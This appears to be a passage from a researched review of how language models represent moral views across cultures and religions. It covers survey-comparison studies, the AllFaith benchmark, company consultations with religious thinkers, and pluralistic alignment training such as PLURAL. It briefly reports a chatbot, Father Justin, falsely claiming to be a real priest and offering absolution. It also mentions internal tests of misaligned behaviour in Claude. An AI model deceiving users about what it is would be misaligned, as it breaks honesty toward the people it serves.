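Researchers at Utrecht University led by Hadi Mohammadi used the World Values Survey and a 2013 Pew survey of 39 countries in three further studies. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found that five models' moral scores varied far less between countries than the survey answers did. On a scale from −1 to 1, the variance between countries averaged 0.075 per topic in the World Values Survey, compared with 0.004 to 0.021 in the models' scores. For homosexuality, one of the topics that divide countries most, the variance was 0.209 in the survey and 0.002 in the scores of a model called BLOOM.

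However, these five models were tiny. Each had fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and some were versions of GPT-2 from 2019. There is also no natural way to convert word probabilities into survey ratings, so the exact amount of compression depends partly on the conversion the researchers chose.

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of models. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.50 with the World Values Survey and 0.62 with Pew's survey. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 had negative correlations (−0.33 and −0.60), so it tended to give higher scores where people gave lower ones. A large model therefore does not necessarily predict moral opinion well.

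The survey averages in both studies are too low because the researchers coded "don't know" and missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1. People who gave no opinion therefore counted as stricter than people who answered "never justifiable". If a fifth of a country's respondents decline to answer and the rest average 5, the country's score falls to 4. This matters most for sensitive topics, which more people may decline to discuss.

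The third study, *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025), coded missing answers as the midpoint of the scale and used a more elaborate prompt. It told each of 20 models to recall the country's norms, reason about whether people there would accept the act, and then give a score. Claude 3 Opus's scores correlated with the World Values Survey at 0.90, and GPT-4o's at 0.89. In another study, which simply asked for a rating, GPT-4o's correlation with the same survey was only 0.50. The two studies differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a model's correlation with the survey depends heavily on how researchers ask.

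Even the models with the highest correlations made large errors on some topics. For homosexuality, their predictions were off by an average of 0.31 on the scale from −1 to 1, or about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. The correlation for Western regions averaged 0.82 across models, compared with 0.61 elsewhere. This gap may reflect a shortage of non-Western training text, as Mohammadi and colleagues suggest, but correlations also tend to be lower when there is less variation to predict. If people in a country condemn nearly everything on the list, a model can have a low correlation there without making larger errors.

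### Moral foundations in 19 populations

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, used the moral foundations questionnaire that Atari and colleagues had given to people in 19 nations. For each nation, six models answered the 36 statements 50 times as a person from that nation. Münker concludes that the models understate moral differences and represent Western populations better than others.

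The published figures don't support these conclusions well. On a scale from 1 to 5, two answers can be at most 4 points apart, yet some of the reported average differences between models and people are larger, up to 4.79. The figures therefore allow rough comparisons at best. Even so, the models were slightly closer on average to the five African populations (a difference of 1.42) than to the five European ones (1.57).

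The models' answers were furthest from those of Japanese respondents (2.97), who may avoid the top of the scale. If so, a model that strongly agreed with most statements would be far from the Japanese average even if it described Japanese morality well.

The evidence for flattening also varies by model. Mistral 7B's answers for different nations were statistically indistinguishable on 34 of the 36 statements, but Qwen 2.5 7B's answers differed significantly on 34 of them. This doesn't show that Qwen represented each nation accurately, because the differences could be wrong.

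Qwen is a Chinese model, and a developer's nationality might influence a model's values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) used the same questionnaire, along with the World Values Survey's 19 ethics questions, and concluded that American values persist in Chinese models.

### Four ways to mention a country

In July 2026, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested newer models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, 24 of them on morality and worldview. They compared the models' answers with those of people in 13 countries, using seven languages. Each model first answered in English with no country mentioned. The researchers then tried four changes:

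- They translated the question into another language without naming a country.
- They added a statement that the user came from the country.
- They told the model to answer as if it came from the country.
- They asked the model to predict how someone from the country would answer.

The table shows how much closer each change brought the model to people's answers, on a scale where the greatest possible distance is 1. Negative numbers mean the model moved further away.

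| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as if from there | Predict the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. It reduced GPT-5.4's distance from people's answers by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Part of the remaining distance reflects disagreement within each country, which a model's single answer to each question can't capture. Gemini's result is less certain because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions.

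The models improved most for countries whose values differ sharply from those of English-speaking countries, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction brought its answers for Britain only 0.010 closer to the survey results. The models were also much better at adjusting their answers about religion than about trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 broadly reproduced the order of countries from least to most religious, but it missed the unusually high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents report and placed several low-trust countries too close to the middle. Newer models therefore still compress differences between countries on some topics, though GPT-5.4 clearly distinguishes between countries, which BLOOM hardly did.

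Models built for a particular language did not do better. For three Arab countries, the predictions of the Arabic model Jais moved away from people's views (−0.022), while those of all four large models moved closer. But Jais is much smaller than the leading general models, so the comparison can't show whether a large model trained mainly on Arabic would do better.

### Changing the language of the question

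Wedgwood and colleagues found little sign that asking a language model a moral question in a particular language, such as asking about divorce in Spanish, brings its answer closer to the views of people who speak that language. Translating the question changed the models' answers noticeably, but three of the four models ended up slightly further from those views.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested 19 models in many more languages. They wrote 460 crash dilemmas based on the Moral Machine and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. They measured each model's preferences on the Moral Machine's six main factors, such as age and social status. They then compared these preferences with Moral Machine users' choices and combined the differences into a misalignment score, from 0 (identical) to 2.45 (opposite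 on all six).

Only three models, all versions of Llama 3, scored below 0.6, equivalent to a difference of roughly 25 percentage points on each preference. GPT-4o mini scored worst, mainly because it was too consistent. For example, it always spared humans over pets, while human users sometimes spared the pets. A model therefore scores worse for following a clear rule if people disagree about that rule.

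How closely the models matched people's judgements clearly depended on the language of the question. Llama 3.1 70B, the model closest to people overall, had a misalignment score of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. Most models did no worse in languages with fewer speakers, which is surprising because those languages usually have less training text.

Some of the differences between a model's answers in two languages, such as Hindi and Spanish, may come from wording rather than culture, since translation also changes the wording. Jin and colleagues tested the effect of wording by rephrasing each dilemma in five ways for two Llama models in 14 languages. At least four of the five versions produced the same choice in 76% of cases, compared with the 37.5% expected from random choices. The models were therefore fairly consistent, but in about a quarter of cases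 the five versions split three to two.

The human side of the comparison is also imprecise. The Moral Machine grouped its users by country, not by language, so the researchers had to match languages to countries using numbers of speakers. People in Mexico and Spain may have different moral preferences, but the researchers gave the models the same Spanish text for both countries.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, avoided part of this problem by including judgments that researchers had collected separately from speakers of each language. The study, whose later version includes models from 2026, covers 13 models and six languages. Of its four sets of moral questions, two were originally in English and one in Chinese. The fourth, UniMoral, has its own dilemmas and human judgments in all six languages. They used weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1, to measure the models'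 agreement with people.

On UniMoral, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Poor translation can't explain these gaps because the dilemmas weren't translations. On the Chinese questions, however, the models did best in Russian (0.51), slightly ahead of English, Chinese and Spanish.

The Hindi score is too low to be explained by moral disagreement alone. On a question with two possible answers, random guessing would score about 0.5 or more. Some models may have misunderstood the Hindi instructions or failed to give a usable answer. UniMoral's dilemmas also differ between languages, and the Hindi ones may be harder.

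Models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues found that one model, Qwen3.5-27B, reasoned mostly about consequences in every language except Hindi, in which it more often appealed to duties. They conclude that changing the language changes a model's verdicts but doesn't make its reasoning reflect the values of that language's speakers. The results for this model fit that conclusion, but another model classified most of the explanations, and a human expert checked only 40 of them, all in English or Hindi.

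### More capable models and the American average

Most of the tests so far concern how well models match or predict particular populations. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, instead asked 21 models to give their own ratings of 116 short scenarios, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same scenarios for a study published in 2015.

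Most models judged cruelty, unfairness and violations of liberty more harshly than the Americans did. They were more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and violations of purity, and the difference was greatest for disloyalty. Earlier research found a similar pattern among American liberals. For almost every company, newer and more capable models were further from the American average than older and smaller ones.

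The finding is compatible with the high correlations in *EvalMORAAL*, because predicting a population's views is different from sharing them. A person who reads widely may become better at predicting what conservatives think while becoming less conservative.

The evidence for the trend is mostly visual. Kirgis plotted each model's ratings as a single point on a chart, and the more capable models lay further from the human point. Kirgis acknowledges that the study can't show which stage of training is responsible. One possibility is that companies train their models to be honest, and honesty often conflicts with loyalty in the scenarios. For example, a model trained this way may rate an employee as doing little wrong when he admits that his company had a bad year.

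The baseline also includes only Americans. Egyptians put much more emphasis on loyalty than Irish people do, so a model that is lenient about disloyalty may be far from Egyptian opinion but close to Irish opinion. The study therefore doesn't show that capable models are moving away from human moral opinion in general.

### From survey answers to moral advice

Users who ask a model for advice don't normally ask it to answer on a ten-point scale. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found gaps between the abstract principles models endorse and their judgments of particular cases. For example, a model might rate loyalty as very important and still tell an employee to report a dishonest friend. Multiple-choice answers also can't show what a model leaves out of its advice. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026)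 examines one such omission, religion.

Of the four prompts in the July 2026 test, the one that states the user's country is closest to an ordinary conversation. It barely changed GPT-5.4's distance from local opinion (0.007), while asking the model for a prediction changed it ten times as much. Knowledge that a model uses in predictions may therefore have little influence on its advice. Developers who want to know how a chatbot advises Jordanians would learn more by studying realistic requests from Jordanian users than by asking it what Jordanians believe.

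It's also unclear whether the advice should move closer to local opinion. A Jordanian user may be asking because she disagrees with her neighbours. Some population averages are poor moral targets anyway. Moral Machine users favoured executives over homeless people, so a model that treated the two equally would get a worse misalignment score than one with the users' bias. A model that ignored age, as German law requires of driverless cars, would also score worse.

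Accurate predictions of local opinion can still improve advice. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her husband was entitled to hit her, and most people around her would say he was. The chatbot should not agree with them, but if it can predict their reaction, it can warn her that her relatives may take his side, and it can help her find someone who won't.

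## Religion in chatbot answers and in company consultations

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* examines whether chatbots mention religion when people ask about everyday moral and personal problems. Its researchers, mostly from four religiously affiliated American universities, created a test called the AllFaith benchmark and published it in May 2026. The test has 150 questions that don't mention religion, such as how to practise forgiveness, how to get over depression and whether friends may lie to each other.

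### The AllFaith benchmark

The researchers took 109 questions from real conversations with ChatGPT and 41 from religious sources. They asked 27 models each question once, with no other instructions. Another model scored the answers from 0 (no religion) to 4 (mostly religious), and the researchers counted every score above 0 as 1. An answer that mentioned God, prayer or a rabbi in passing could therefore count the same as a mostly religious one.

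The average was 0.084, meaning that about one in twelve answers mentioned religion. Most models scored close to 0.1, but xAI's Grok 4.20 scored noticeably higher.

The researchers surveyed 1,125 Americans about a larger pool of 343 questions. Each person read ten of them and rated, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. The typical rating was about 3, or "maybe". Religious people gave higher ratings than non-religious people, whose ratings were still moderate.

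The researchers then kept the 150 questions on which people's expectations and the models' answers differed most, so the score of 0.084 doesn't measure how often chatbots mention religion in personal advice generally. The full pool of 343 questions gives fairer evidence. In that pool, the correlation between people's expectations and the models' mentions of religion was only about 0.26, so models often fail to bring up religion where people most expect it.

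The survey asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, and someone may expect a neighbour to bring up God without wanting a chatbot to do so.

The paper is inconsistent about where models leave religion out most. It concludes that they mention religion more readily for abstract questions, such as what happens after death, than for practical problems such as grief. But when it describes the benchmark results, it lists grief among the higher-scoring topics, and meaning and purpose among the lower-scoring ones.

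### One question and its score

In one of the 150 questions, a user who had made many mistakes in the past year asked what to do. GPT-5.4 advised the user to list the mistakes, fix what they could, apologise to anyone they had hurt and write a few rules for the next year. If the mistakes involved serious harm or overwhelming shame, it suggested "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor".

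This answer scored 0. The 27 models averaged 0.04 on the question, while people's expectation of religion, converted to the same scale, was 0.63. The researchers object that the answer ignores confession, repentance and forgiveness as religious traditions understand them. The answer does include much of the practical side of repentance, since Jewish and Christian teachers also tell people to admit a wrong, make amends and resolve to change. But GPT-5.4 didn't mention God's forgiveness, which may be what a believer needs most.

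The zero is hard to reconcile with the scoring rules, which give credit for a passing mention of a religious leader. A spiritual advisor could be a religious leader, such as a priest or a rabbi, but isn't always one. If the scoring model often misses borderline cases like this, the benchmark makes chatbots look more secular than they are. The researchers acknowledge that its reliability needs more testing.

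### Is leaving religion out a bias?

The researchers call a model's systematic failure to include a relevant perspective "omissive bias". In their informal trials, models often suggested talking to a friend, teacher or coach, but rarely to a pastor or an imam. They recommended meditation but not prayer. The researchers don't consider this hostility to religion, but they argue that secular advice isn't necessarily neutral. For example, GPT-5.4 treated guilt partly as a psychological problem by warning the user about "distorted thinking". A believer might see the same guilt as an accurate sense of having sinned.

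On the other hand, the user hasn't mentioned religion, and the model has no information about which religion, if any, the user follows. Unrequested advice to pray can feel like preaching. Religious advice given without that information would probably reflect the majority's religion, which would do little to reassure members of religious minorities, such as the Jewish participants in San Francisco. Users who want a religious answer can also ask for one.

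Another of the benchmark's questions is "How old is the universe?" People's expectation that religion would come up was 0.65, but no model mentioned it. GPT-5.4 answered that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and the researchers criticize it for leaving out creation narratives and young-earth views. The model was right to leave them out, because the question has a factual answer and many people's expectation of religion is a poor reason to include it.

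The case for mentioning religion is much stronger when a model is already listing people who could help. Adding clergy to a list of friends and therapists takes two words and doesn't assume that the user is religious. The researchers recommend presenting religion as one possible source of help, or asking whether the user would like a religious perspective. Asking avoids guessing wrongly about the user's beliefs, but it would become tiresome if a chatbot did it in every conversation about a break-up.

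### What counting mentions can't detect

A test that rewards any mention of religion can't tell good religious advice from bad. The table shows how four invented additions to the answer about past mistakes should score under the benchmark's rules.

| Addition to the answer | Score | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "You could talk to a priest." | 1 | The user may be Hindu |
| "Muslims must confess to an imam." | 1 | Islam has no such rule |
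| "Ignore any guilt your religion taught you." | 1 | It dismisses the user's beliefs |
| "Admit what you did, make amends and don't repeat it." | 0 | It gives advice that many religions share |

A developer could get a perfect score by adding the first sentence to every answer. The researchers acknowledge that they measure whether religion appears, not how well a model handles it.

The scoring instructions also fit some religions better than others. Their examples are God, moral laws, commandments, prayer, repentance, holy texts, pastors, bishops and imams. A suggestion to make an offering to one's ancestors should count as religious, but it is unlike any of these examples. Of the 41 questions from religious sources, 26 came from Latter-day Saint (Mormon) materials and the rest from Protestant, Catholic and Jewish contributors. Despite the benchmark's name, none came from Muslim, Hindu or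 Buddhist organisations.

### Meetings between AI companies and religious thinkers

AI companies began asking religious thinkers for advice on how their models should behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this most publicly. In March 2026 it invited 15 Christian scholars to its San Francisco headquarters. A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox participants, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. By May the company had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), which does not name the groups.

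Participants in the March meetings told Scientific American that the aim was to refine Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic uses in training that describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, thought Anthropic had realised that its models' power was outgrowing its "in-house wisdom". He found the staff sincere, but said participants wondered what anyone would do with the information.

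The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that Anthropic also wanted to use the meetings to raise the possibility of AI consciousness. Many participants had to sign agreements not to reveal the company's unpublished research. The reporter interviewed 20 religious and philosophical thinkers involved in the meetings. Many arrived doubting that AI models might have feelings or awareness, and many left ready to take the idea seriously, so Anthropic was influencing its advisers as well as learning from them.

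Less is publicly known about similar work at other companies. OpenAI joined Anthropic at a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York in spring 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026). The groups present included the Hindu Temple Society of North America, the Sikh Coalition and the Baha'i International Community. The organisers planned further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi, and hope that companies will eventually follow shared principles. *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) reports that representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have met with the Vatican, and that Microsoft has also approached religious groups.

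### The pope's encyclical on AI

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on artificial intelligence. The letter is about 40,000 words long and calls for AI to be "disarmed". According to Scientific American, the pope rejects the assumption that technical power gives anyone the right to govern, but not AI itself. He also objects to companies imposing the power of algorithms on people secretly and from above.

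Leo was the first pope to present an encyclical in person, according to National Catholic Reporter (2026), and one of the speakers beside him was Chris Olah, an atheist who co-founded Anthropic. In his speech, which Anthropic (2026) published in full, Olah said that every leading AI company has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and asked for outside critics to say when companies are failing. He wanted the Church's help with three questions: how to share AI's gains with the global poor, how people and families can flourish when AI is everywhere, and what AI models are.

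In an article about teaching chatbots right from wrong, Fauria quotes a remark from Olah's speech that "these are not questions a lab can answer". Olah was talking about human flourishing, including parents' worries about their children's minds, but elsewhere in the speech he said that choosing a model's character is a question for religion, philosophy and society in general.

*NYT* (Hale, 2026), a newsletter article about the New York Times investigation, reports that Olah proposed withdrawing from the event because of what an advance copy of the encyclical said about AI consciousness. His presence therefore did not mean that Anthropic and the Vatican agreed.

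### What changed in the models?

Anthropic has described an experiment that came out of a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, where participants discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a brief reminder of its own ethical commitments. Claude tended to use the tool just before consequential actions. When Anthropic built the tool into Claude's decision process, Claude showed much less misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against what the developer intends) in several internal tests.

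Anthropic gave no figures and said it was still working out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. It could separate the two effects by giving Claude a tool that interrupts the task with an irrelevant sentence. Even if the reminder matters, the idea has little to do with any particular religion, because a secular mentor can do the same.

The constitution dates from January 2026, two months before the March meetings, but religious advisers may have influenced it earlier. Anthropic sought comments from people of different traditions while writing it, and Aleteia (2026) reports that Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest and former technology executive, contributed to revisions. But the benchmark's researchers found almost no mention of religion in either the constitution or OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec.

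In May, Anthropic said it hoped the meetings might inform the constitution, Claude's training and the behaviours it tests. As of early December 2026, none of the companies appears to have documented a change to a released model or its written principles that resulted from the 2026 consultations. Some advice may have had unpublished effects, but outsiders cannot check this.

### Averages and extracted rules

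In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". The "or whatever" suggests he was speaking loosely more than describing a design. A literal average would require someone to choose the weights. It might also produce compromises that satisfy nobody, such as a position halfway between Israeli and German law, which conflict over whether doctors may switch off a dying patient's ventilator.

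Anthropic says it doesn't want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview. It wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor". In the constitution, Anthropic says that good values means genuine care combined with practical wisdom, rather than a fixed set of correct values. It mainly wants religious thinkers to help it understand how good character develops, and it could learn something about that without deciding whose view on abortion is right.

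Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, attended a meeting between Anthropic's staff and Christians of several denominations. The staff explained their models in simple terms, and the guests then discussed questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. Sullivan found the discussion more rigorous than her discussions with other technology companies. Business Report (2026) quotes her as saying that a year earlier she wouldn't have described Anthropic as a company that cares about religious ethics. She is well placed to judge the quality of the discussion, but her account can't show whether it affected Claude.

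Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to the idea that a company can extract moral principles from religions. He thinks this treats religion as a rule book, which suits religions centred on scripture, mainly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. It can distort traditions that don't see themselves primarily as systems of ethics, and it ignores how people live their religion. The research in Fiji supports his last point. Most iTaukei are Christians, but they expected God to emphasise outcomes, which a company could not have learned from Christian scripture alone.

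Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religious studies, questions the list of religions itself. She says the people who practised what we now call Buddhism and Hinduism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. This history is a reason to doubt that one Hindu invited to a company's consultation can speak for Hinduism as a whole. The categories still have some use, since hundreds of millions of people now call themselves Hindus.

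Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, accepts that religions learn from each other. He thinks they absorb new ideas organically over time, whereas AI may mix everything together and "make sense of none of it". The result could be a bland middle position, or one that favours Western religions.

In AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*, Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister who took part in the March meetings, writes that Anthropic had asked how Claude should respond to users in such despair that they might harm themselves. At an earlier discussion, a Catholic had suggested reminding them that they are children of God and can find a way back through repentance. A Buddhist had said that the problem is attachment and that we must remember we have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to combine the two perspectives, and Cootsona wondered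 how that was possible.

Claude can't coherently tell one person both that God made them in his image and that they have no soul. It could offer each view to users who hold it, or describe both and say where each comes from. In an emergency, it could leave the doctrines aside, because a Catholic and a Buddhist can agree that the person should get help immediately. The disagreement matters more later, when the person asks why life is worth living.

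Cootsona's account of what the Buddhist said is also second-hand. Hindu, Sikh and Baha'i representatives attended some of the 2026 meetings, but the articles by Fauria, Scientific American and The Philadelphia Inquirer don't quote any of them. Outsiders therefore know much more about what Christians thought of the process than about what members of other religions thought.

### Secular objections

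Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, calls the consultations a distraction at best. She thinks technology companies naively hoped to find universal principles of ethics, realised there were none, and are now turning to religion to deal with the ambiguity. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that discussing how to make AI good assumes that companies should build it at all.

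Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, doubts it is worth asking whether executives are sincere. She would judge companies by what they do and by the incentives their business creates. She also worries that religious language in Silicon Valley encourages tribal feeling and obedience to leaders. Green answers the charge of "ethics washing" by saying that religious thinkers would quickly notice insincerity. That may be true, but Véliz's test is about conduct, and a company can listen sincerely and still ignore the advice.

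An essay published by the Cosmos Institute raises the concern that Anthropic designs Claude's moral education in detail, with a constitution, training and tests, but has no comparable plan for how using Claude affects people's own moral judgement. Its author thinks a good teacher should leave students better able to judge for themselves. A chatbot that always supplies the right passage of scripture, for example, could leave a believer with less practice in working out what their religion requires.

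### Assistants built for one religion

Developers can avoid mixing traditions by building an assistant for a single religion. Magisterium AI, which the technology company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers questions about Catholicism. It searches a library of Church documents, such as encyclicals, council decrees and canon law, and cites the ones it uses. Evaluators can check an answer about baptism, for example, against the documents it cites, which gives them a clearer standard than they have for a general chatbot. They still have to measure how common mistakes are and judge whether an accurate quotation suits the person asking.

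A religious chatbot also needs more than accurate doctrine. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, released an animated chatbot called Father Justin. It told users that it was a real priest and offered to absolve their sins, which in Catholic teaching only an ordained priest can do. Within days, Catholic Answers made the character a layman. Keane's objection would lead us to expect this kind of failure, because absolution depends on who is speaking as well as on the words.

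An assistant built for one religion would also have to handle disagreements within that religion. An assistant for Jewish law, for example, would have to answer questions about ventilators, on which Justice Elon and the rabbis behind Israel's Dying Patient Act reached different conclusions. Its developers could present both opinions or choose one, and they would have to decide which rabbis' rulings to include.

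## Training models on the values of different communities

Developers can ask many members of a community which answers they prefer and train a model on their choices, instead of choosing authorities for the model to follow. The standard method assumes that everyone judges answers by the same values, so it works badly when communities disagree.

### How a model learns from pairs of answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers recruit people called annotators, who usually read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model to these choices, which gives every answer a number called its reward, and train the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

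Developers also need a rule that connects rewards to choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets out the usual one, the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(first answer preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if higher by 2, 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the annotators' choices as likely as possible.

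A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the same formula without a separate reward model. It trains the language model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

### The averaging problem

The formula gives an answer the same reward whoever is judging it. Suppose a user asks whether to report a dishonest cousin to the police, and 90% of people in country A but only 30% in country B prefer the answer "yes". If developers pool equal numbers of choices from both countries, 60% favour "yes", and its reward is about 0.41 higher than that for "no". A model trained to maximise reward will therefore favour "yes" in both countries, although 70% of people in B prefer "no". It may also say "yes" almost every time, because training rewards giving the more popular answer rather than reproducing the 60–40 split.

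The outcome depends on where the annotators live. In this example, "yes" wins if more than a third of the choices come from country A, so a company that recruited four-fifths of its annotators in B would train its model to answer "no" everywhere.

According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), when there are more than two answers, the fitted rewards rank them by a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often people prefer it to the others. Suppose three communities of equal size each have a different favourite, but all rank the same compromise second. Two of the three communities prefer the compromise to any given favourite, so it wins, although it is nobody's first choice. That may be a good result when siblings are deciding how to share a parent's care. But *AllotNet* (2026), which is about allocating humanitarian aid, warns that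 a single reward fitted to many cultures' judgements could produce a rule that none of them holds.

A single choice also doesn't record how strongly an annotator feels. If 60% of annotators slightly prefer an answer and 40% find it deeply offensive, that answer still wins. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proposes measuring how long annotators take to choose, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong.

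Other researchers replace the single reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that learn a range of scores for each answer, or separate rewards for different groups. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes learning a few shared reward functions and giving each annotator a personal mixture of them, then using the annotators' rewards as a simulated jury. These methods need suitable data. According to a result cited in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, developers can't identify the different types of annotator from pairwise choices alone, and need rankings of at least three answers.

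### Three aims for a model that serves people who disagree

Pluralistic alignment means designing an AI system to serve people with different values, instead of fitting it to one averaged set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. The table applies them to the question "Is it wrong to move my mother into a care home?"

| Aim | What the model does | Example |
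|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents the range of reasonable views | "Some people believe children should care for their parents at home. Others think a good care home can be kinder to both of you. Many would say it depends on what she wants." |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a requested perspective | The user asks for a Confucian view, and the model explains the duty to care for one's parents |
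| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a population does | If half the population says "yes", the model says "yes" in half of its conversations |

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or a significant part of the population agrees with it. They accept that a badly chosen range of answers can create false balance, making a weak view appear as strong as a well-supported one. An earlier system for Overton pluralism combined several community models with another model that summarised their views, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to do the whole task.

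Steerable pluralism lets users choose a perspective, but the developer still decides which ones to offer, and a model may reduce a perspective to a stereotype. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but much less suitable for advice, because chance would determine whether the model told the daughter in the example that she is doing wrong or that she is doing nothing wrong.

There is some evidence that ordinary alignment training makes models less representative. Sorensen and colleagues compared several older models before and after this training, and found that the answers of all of them moved further from the spread of people's answers to international opinion questions. The distance for Google's Gemma 7B, for example, rose from 0.33 to 0.51 when compared with answers from Japan, and from 0.36 to 0.52 with answers from the United States.

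Choosing one of the three aims doesn't settle whose views count. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) imagine two equally large groups, in which 80% and 20% of people choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is wrong about both groups, but still matches the combined population's 50%. Wu and Bodhwani also found 29 papers that specify both an aim and a real group of people to compare the model with. Only four of them pursued Overton pluralism, and none of those four examined countries or demographic groups separately.

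### How PLURAL turns survey answers into training data

Most preference data come from Western annotators, and recruiting representative groups in dozens of countries would be expensive. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues at Cornell University therefore built *PLURAL*, a dataset published in July 2026, from an existing survey, the Integrated Values Survey. It combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries.

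They kept the 41 of the survey's 59 question groups that concern how people should behave or which goals are worth pursuing, such as whether children should learn obedience. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal practice, such as how often someone attends religious services. They then selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

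Survey answers are too brief to train a chatbot on, so the team used language models to turn them into realistic requests for advice. A model received one person's demographic details and their answers to one group of survey questions. It wrote five questions the person might ask a chatbot, each with an answer the person would probably prefer and one they would probably reject. Each question and its two answers form a preference triplet. A model then expanded both answers to the length of a normal chatbot reply.

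In one triplet, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike for better safety after two accidents in a month. The preferred answer advises against joining and suggests reporting the danger to the company or a government safety agency.

The paper reports a total of about 500,000 triplets, but 2,000 people with five triplets each for 41 groups of questions would make 410,000. The lower figure also fits better with the roughly 17,000 to 19,000 triplets used to train each country's model.

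The conversion preserved much of the survey's information. A simple statistical model could identify which of five countries people came from 89% of the time using their original answers and 78% of the time using the generated ones, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers also read 50 triplets and found that 98% reflected the respondent's values. There were occasional mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

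### What improved after training on PLURAL

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the versions against GLOBE, a study of over 17,000 middle managers that scores 62 societies on nine dimensions, including assertiveness and acceptance of hierarchy. Each version answered 900 dilemmas, such as whether a company should pay bonuses equally or by merit. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 7, and the team compared each version's average ratings with its country's GLOBE scores.

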